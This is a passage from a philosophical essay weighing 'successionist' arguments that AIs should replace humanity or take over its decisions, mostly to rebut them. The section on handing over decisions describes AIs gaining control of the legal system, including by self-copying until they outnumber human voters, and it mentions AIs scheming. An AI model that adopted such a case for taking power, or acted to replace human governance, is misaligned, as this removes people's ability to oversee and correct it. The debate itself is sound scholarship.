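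Even if all three premises are true, they don't support human extinction. Dietrich says that once such machines exist, our existence will be pointless at best and harmful at worst. But machines that capable and kind could protect children and animals from us, which would make our continued existence less harmful. The Copernican turn also requires taking other people's hopes seriously, and billions of people hope to have children and grandchildren. Dietrich could reply that the harm we do to other animals outweighs those hopes. That harm is enormous, but we could stop doing it without dying out.

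### Huxley's possible reply

Huxley accepted a version of premise 2, since he thought every child is born with an instinct of unlimited self-assertion. But near the end of *Evolution and Ethics* he wrote that "much may be done to change the nature of man himself", and gave the sheepdog as an example of what intelligence had already achieved. This is an awkward reply to Dietrich, because people turned wolves into dogs by selective breeding, which Huxley refused to apply to humans. That left him with education, law and better living conditions, which can teach people self-control but have to teach it again to each generation.

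Huxley could answer that this is good enough. Gardeners don't give up a garden because the weeds keep coming back, and premise 1 requires only that we improve, not that we become perfect.

Others want to go further than education. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, cite the bioethicists Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu, who argue that social measures are not enough and that people urgently need *moral bioenhancement*, biological changes that would make them behave better. If engineers can learn to build sympathy into a machine, doctors might learn to strengthen it in a person. Huxley, who mocked the idea of pigeons acting as their own breeder, would have asked who was fit to decide what counts as an improvement. But that question is just as hard for Dietrich, because the humans designing his machines would have all the tendencies he complains of.

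### Handing over decisions

In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) makes a similar contrast between humans and AIs but doesn't call for extinction. People can build AIs with moral aims in mind, whereas humans come from a "blind and morally indifferent evolutionary process". AIs could therefore be much more compassionate and honest than we are, as well as cleverer and faster. The blogger concludes that AIs should eventually make most high-stakes decisions, but only after we have strong evidence that they aren't scheming and they have proved themselves on smaller jobs, such as running a company.

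Under this plan people would survive but would no longer govern. Bentham's Bulldog compares it to representative democracy, in which voters also hand power to others. But voters can dismiss their representatives, whereas a full handoff would give AIs control of the legal system. One suggested route is to give AIs political rights and let them gain power by outnumbering human voters. A single AI that doubled its copies every day would outnumber 60 million human voters in 26 days.

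The blogger replies that keeping humans in power could exclude far more beings, if there are eventually huge numbers of AIs with interests. That is a good reason to protect those AIs, but it doesn't show that they should govern us. The blogger also suggests a compromise in which humans keep the nearby resources and AIs decide what happens in distant parts of space. Many people on both sides could accept this, though humans would have to trust the AIs to keep the agreement.

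### Shiller's better lives

Derek Shiller (2017), in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, argues from how good our successors' lives would be, and not from how well they would behave:

1. We will be able to build AIs with any morally relevant trait we choose, including consciousness, and without our vices.
2. These AIs could have much better lives than people do, and use fewer resources.
3. We should give future generations much better lives if the cost to us is small by comparison, even if this changes who will exist.
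4. Humanity could die out gradually at little cost to the people alive at the time.
5. So, once we can build such AIs, we should let them replace us.

Shiller doesn't want to force anyone to take part. Each generation could be much smaller than the one before, and the last people would have their artificial offspring for company. He leaves open whether refusing would be wrong, and says only that replacing ourselves would be the "good and decent thing" to do.

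Shiller defends premise 3 by starting from a puzzle about future people. Suppose we go on burning coal because it is cheap, and the climate of 2200 is terrible. Our choice also affects who meets whom and when they have children, so the people of 2200 would never have existed under a different policy. If their lives are worth living, we haven't made any of them worse off. Most of us still think we would have done wrong. Shiller infers that the wrong must lie in choosing a future with less well-being over one with more. If so, we also have a reason to choose a future with much more well-being when we can do so at little sacrifice.

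He responds to several objections. To the objection that hardship gives life depth, he replies that designers could give AIs exactly the right amount of it. Another objection is that medicine might one day perfect human beings. He answers that it would still probably be easier to start again than to repair bodies that nobody designed for repair, and that those bodies would still need farmland. To the objection that variety is valuable, he replies that AIs could vary more than people do, and that we could keep a "token number" of humans in small communities.

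That last concession weakens his conclusion. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the Earth's resources can support either 10 billion people with 50 units of well-being each or 100 billion AIs with 90 each. The totals are 500 billion units and 9,000 billion. Setting aside 1% of the resources for 100 million people would leave a total of 8,915 billion, which is less than 1% below the maximum. Someone who cares only about the total would still object, but premise 3 is that we should accept a small loss for a great improvement, which hardly justifies giving up the whole human future to gain less than 1%.

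Premise 4 is also doubtful, because Shiller treats the loss mainly as one of comfort and company. A couple who badly want a daughter and never have one lose something, however comfortable they are. John Danaher argues in *Why we should create artificial offspring* that such offspring could make our lives more meaningful, partly because human-like lives would continue after we die. If he is right, some people would find childlessness easier to bear. But his argument supports creating artificial offspring without giving us a reason to stop having biological children.

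Premise 3 has odd consequences even without AI. If two villages shared a valley, and everyone in one was healthier and more cheerful than anyone in the other and ate less, the premise would seem to imply that the second village should stop having children and leave its fields to the first. Shiller might accept this, as long as nobody forced the villagers. In a footnote, he says it is about as plausible that we should eradicate all animal life on Earth to make room for artificial creatures.

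Most people would rather give up the premise. They could still condemn burning the coal on the grounds that we owe a decent world to whoever lives in it after us. That duty doesn't require us to fill the world with whoever would enjoy it most.

### Consciousness and speciesism

Shiller and Faggella both believe that conscious life matters whoever has it, so neither minds whether our successors are made of flesh or silicon. Faggella compared humanity to a torch carrying the flame of consciousness. People who disagree may be accused of *speciesism*, which means giving a being's interests less weight merely because of its species, as racists do because of race. According to Vox, Larry Page accused Elon Musk of this in 2015, when Musk objected to letting digital minds take over.

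The accusation is fair against someone who says a conscious AI's pain wouldn't matter because the AI runs on silicon. But giving a being's interests equal weight doesn't require giving up your place to it. If a stranger matters as much as you do, you shouldn't rob him, but you needn't leave him your house and disappear. The interests of people who are already here and want a future also deserve equal weight.

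A successionist can get from equal weight to replacement only by adding that it doesn't matter who has the good experiences, as long as there are as many as possible. On that view, painlessly killing a gloomy man in his sleep and replacing him with a cheerful one would be an improvement. Most people think this would wrong the gloomy man, because his life is his own and its value isn't only the happiness in it.

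Successionists can reply that gradual replacement kills nobody, and that we don't wrong people by never conceiving them. By the same reasoning, we don't wrong AIs by never building them, so we don't owe it to them to make room. Successionists therefore have to argue that the world would be better with AIs in our place. Their reply also assumes that everyone willingly stops having children. If a tenth of humanity went on having them, the rest would have to either let humanity continue or force that tenth to stop.

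Even if AI successors were better than us, they might not need to replace us. In *The penalty of Adams*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković (2026) points out that simple cells found new places to live after complex cells evolved, and that birds prospered alongside mammals. He is sympathetic to transhumanism, but thinks people on both sides of the debate wrongly assume that each step in evolution wipes out the one before. His examples show that old and new forms can coexist, though newcomers have driven many species to extinction.

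### Preferring one's own kind

Some opponents of succession accept that AIs might be conscious and might have better lives than ours. They answer that people are entitled to prefer their own kind. A mother doesn't wish to exchange her son for a kinder and cleverer boy, and nobody thinks she is making a mistake. Their argument could go like this:

1. We may give extra weight to those with whom we have a special bond.
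2. Human beings have such a bond with one another and with their descendants.
3. So we may prefer a human future, even if AIs would have better lives.

Successionists reply that racists say much the same about their race. Shiller groups attachment to our species with biases in favour of our own sex and race. But there are limits to what people may do for those they favour. A father may buy his daughter a bicycle but not steal one from the girl next door. Racists harm people who already exist, whereas a couple who choose to have a baby rather than build an AI harm nobody. If conscious AIs already existed, the same limits would forbid us to mistreat them for humanity's benefit.

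Another reply is that AIs are part of our family. Ćirković quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who calls future human-level AIs "literally our descendants" and says that natural selection promotes instincts to favour one's descendants, even very strange ones. The claim about natural selection is another appeal to evolution, and AIs don't carry our genes anyway. A family bond is a more promising argument, since people love adopted children and might come to love an AI that grew up among them. But parents who adopt a child don't usually conclude that they should have no others, so loving AIs as family need not be a reason to let them replace humans.

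Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, tries to make partiality a matter of degree. On his view, an agent should judge an outcome by

*S* = sum of *c* × *w*

where *w* is how well each being is doing and *c* is how closely it is connected to the agent. Connection depends on how much of what makes up the agent's identity, such as memories, relationships and traits, the other being also carries. If *c* is 1 for yourself and 0 for everyone else, you are an egoist. If it is 1 for every conscious being, you are a utilitarian, and you should be willing to let anything that produces slightly more well-being replace you. Hendrycks thinks the right values lie in between.

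Traits that many beings share count for little, because Hendrycks divides the credit for each trait among everyone who has it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a mother's connection to herself is 0.6, to her daughter 0.3, and to the rest of the world combined 0.1. If the daughter's well-being is 60, she adds 18 to the mother's total. Unfamiliar AIs, each with a well-being of 90, could add at most 9, however many there were. An AI that had spent years with the family could count for more.

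This explains how someone could love her daughter more than a billion happy machines without thinking that silicon is worthless. But it gives each stranger almost no weight, which is hard to accept if the stranger is drowning. Hendrycks allows that there may be better ways to measure connection. He would also need to defend the premise that people ought to care in proportion to connection, because measuring it can't show that they should.

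### Value to someone

Sigal Samuel replied in Vox by rejecting the question of whether AIs would be more valuable than people, asking "more valuable to whom?" She argued that value is always value *to someone*, not something that comes from a cosmic vantage point, and that human beings are valuable to human beings.

One can take this in two ways. If Samuel means that nothing would matter in a universe without anyone to care about it, successionists can agree, since they expect conscious AIs to care about things. If she means that value is always relative to the valuer, then people have no reason to give way to beings who are better by some cosmic standard. But AIs would be equally right to put themselves first, and neither side could show that the other was mistaken. Slavery was also valuable to slaveholders, and most of us want to say that they were wrong, and not just in our opinion.

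Lavazza and Vilaça take nearly the opposite position. They hold that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value as sentient, conscious and rational beings, and that their disappearance would be a loss to the universe. They therefore want artificial successors only as a fallback, if something like climate change or an incurable virus is about to cause human extinction.

This view opposes succession more firmly than Samuel's does, but it is also easier to turn into an argument for succession. If people are valuable because they are conscious and rational, something more conscious and more rational might be more valuable. One reply is that we have reason to keep valuable things, not only to produce as much value as possible. People keep an old friend when they meet someone wittier, even if wit first drew them to the friend.

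### Not knowing whether AIs are conscious

Many successionists would lose interest in succession if the successors felt nothing. *AI Successors Worth Creating?* (2024), a commentary on Lavazza and Vilaça, offers a thought experiment. Suppose you could live many extra years and acquire encyclopaedic knowledge or great skill at the piano, but like a sleepwalker, unaware of anything you did. The commentary suggests that few of us would want those years. If so, a civilisation of brilliant machines with no experiences may not be worth much either.

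Nobody has a reliable test for consciousness in AI systems, and Dietrich's claim that consciousness comes automatically with intelligence doesn't provide one. Shiller assumes that we will be able to build conscious minds. He admits it is "very reasonable" to think we could never know whether we had succeeded, but points out that this doesn't affect the moral question. Someone whose only objection to succession was doubt about consciousness would have to drop it if scientists showed that AI systems were conscious.

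Successionists could also accept the risk that AIs are not conscious. With the invented totals of 500 billion units for people and 9,000 billion for AIs, replacement has the higher expected total if there is more than about a 5.6% chance that the AIs are conscious. Someone who cared only about expected totals would therefore replace humanity at 6%, and accept a 94% chance of a world in which nobody feels anything. People who refuse that bet must also care about something else, perhaps about not doing something irreversible when we could wait and find out more. While we wait, we can avoid hurting AIs that might be conscious without letting them replace us.

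### The is-ought gap for defenders of humanity

Some of humanity's defenders also argue from evolution. They say that humanity ought to survive because humans evolved to want to. This argument is no better than the trend argument. If Dietrich is right, humans also evolved to dislike outsiders, and it doesn't follow that we ought to dislike them. Appeals to a built-in preference for our own kind have the same weakness.

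An appeal to what people want now, and not to how they came to want it, has the same gap. "Most people want humanity to continue, so it ought to continue" needs a bridge premise too, and defenders of humanity have at least three to choose from:

- People may favour those to whom they have a special bond.
- Nobody may end humanity's future without people's consent.
- Human life is good in itself, and we ought to preserve it.

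The first gives permission but imposes no duty, so the researcher who told Vox's reporter that he didn't mind if no humans survived wouldn't be doing wrong merely by lacking the feeling. The second gives everyone else grounds to object to a company that builds humanity's replacement without asking them, but it would allow extinction if everybody agreed to it. The third would count against extinction even with everyone's agreement, though its defenders have to explain why AIs couldn't carry on whatever is good about human life.

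Someone can hold all three, and none of them follows from the facts of evolution. Huxley's duty to make life better doesn't settle which to accept either, because it doesn't specify whose lives we should improve. The second premise may also imply more than its defenders intend. If conscious AIs already existed and had a stake in the decision, it would be hard to explain why only humans' consent was required.
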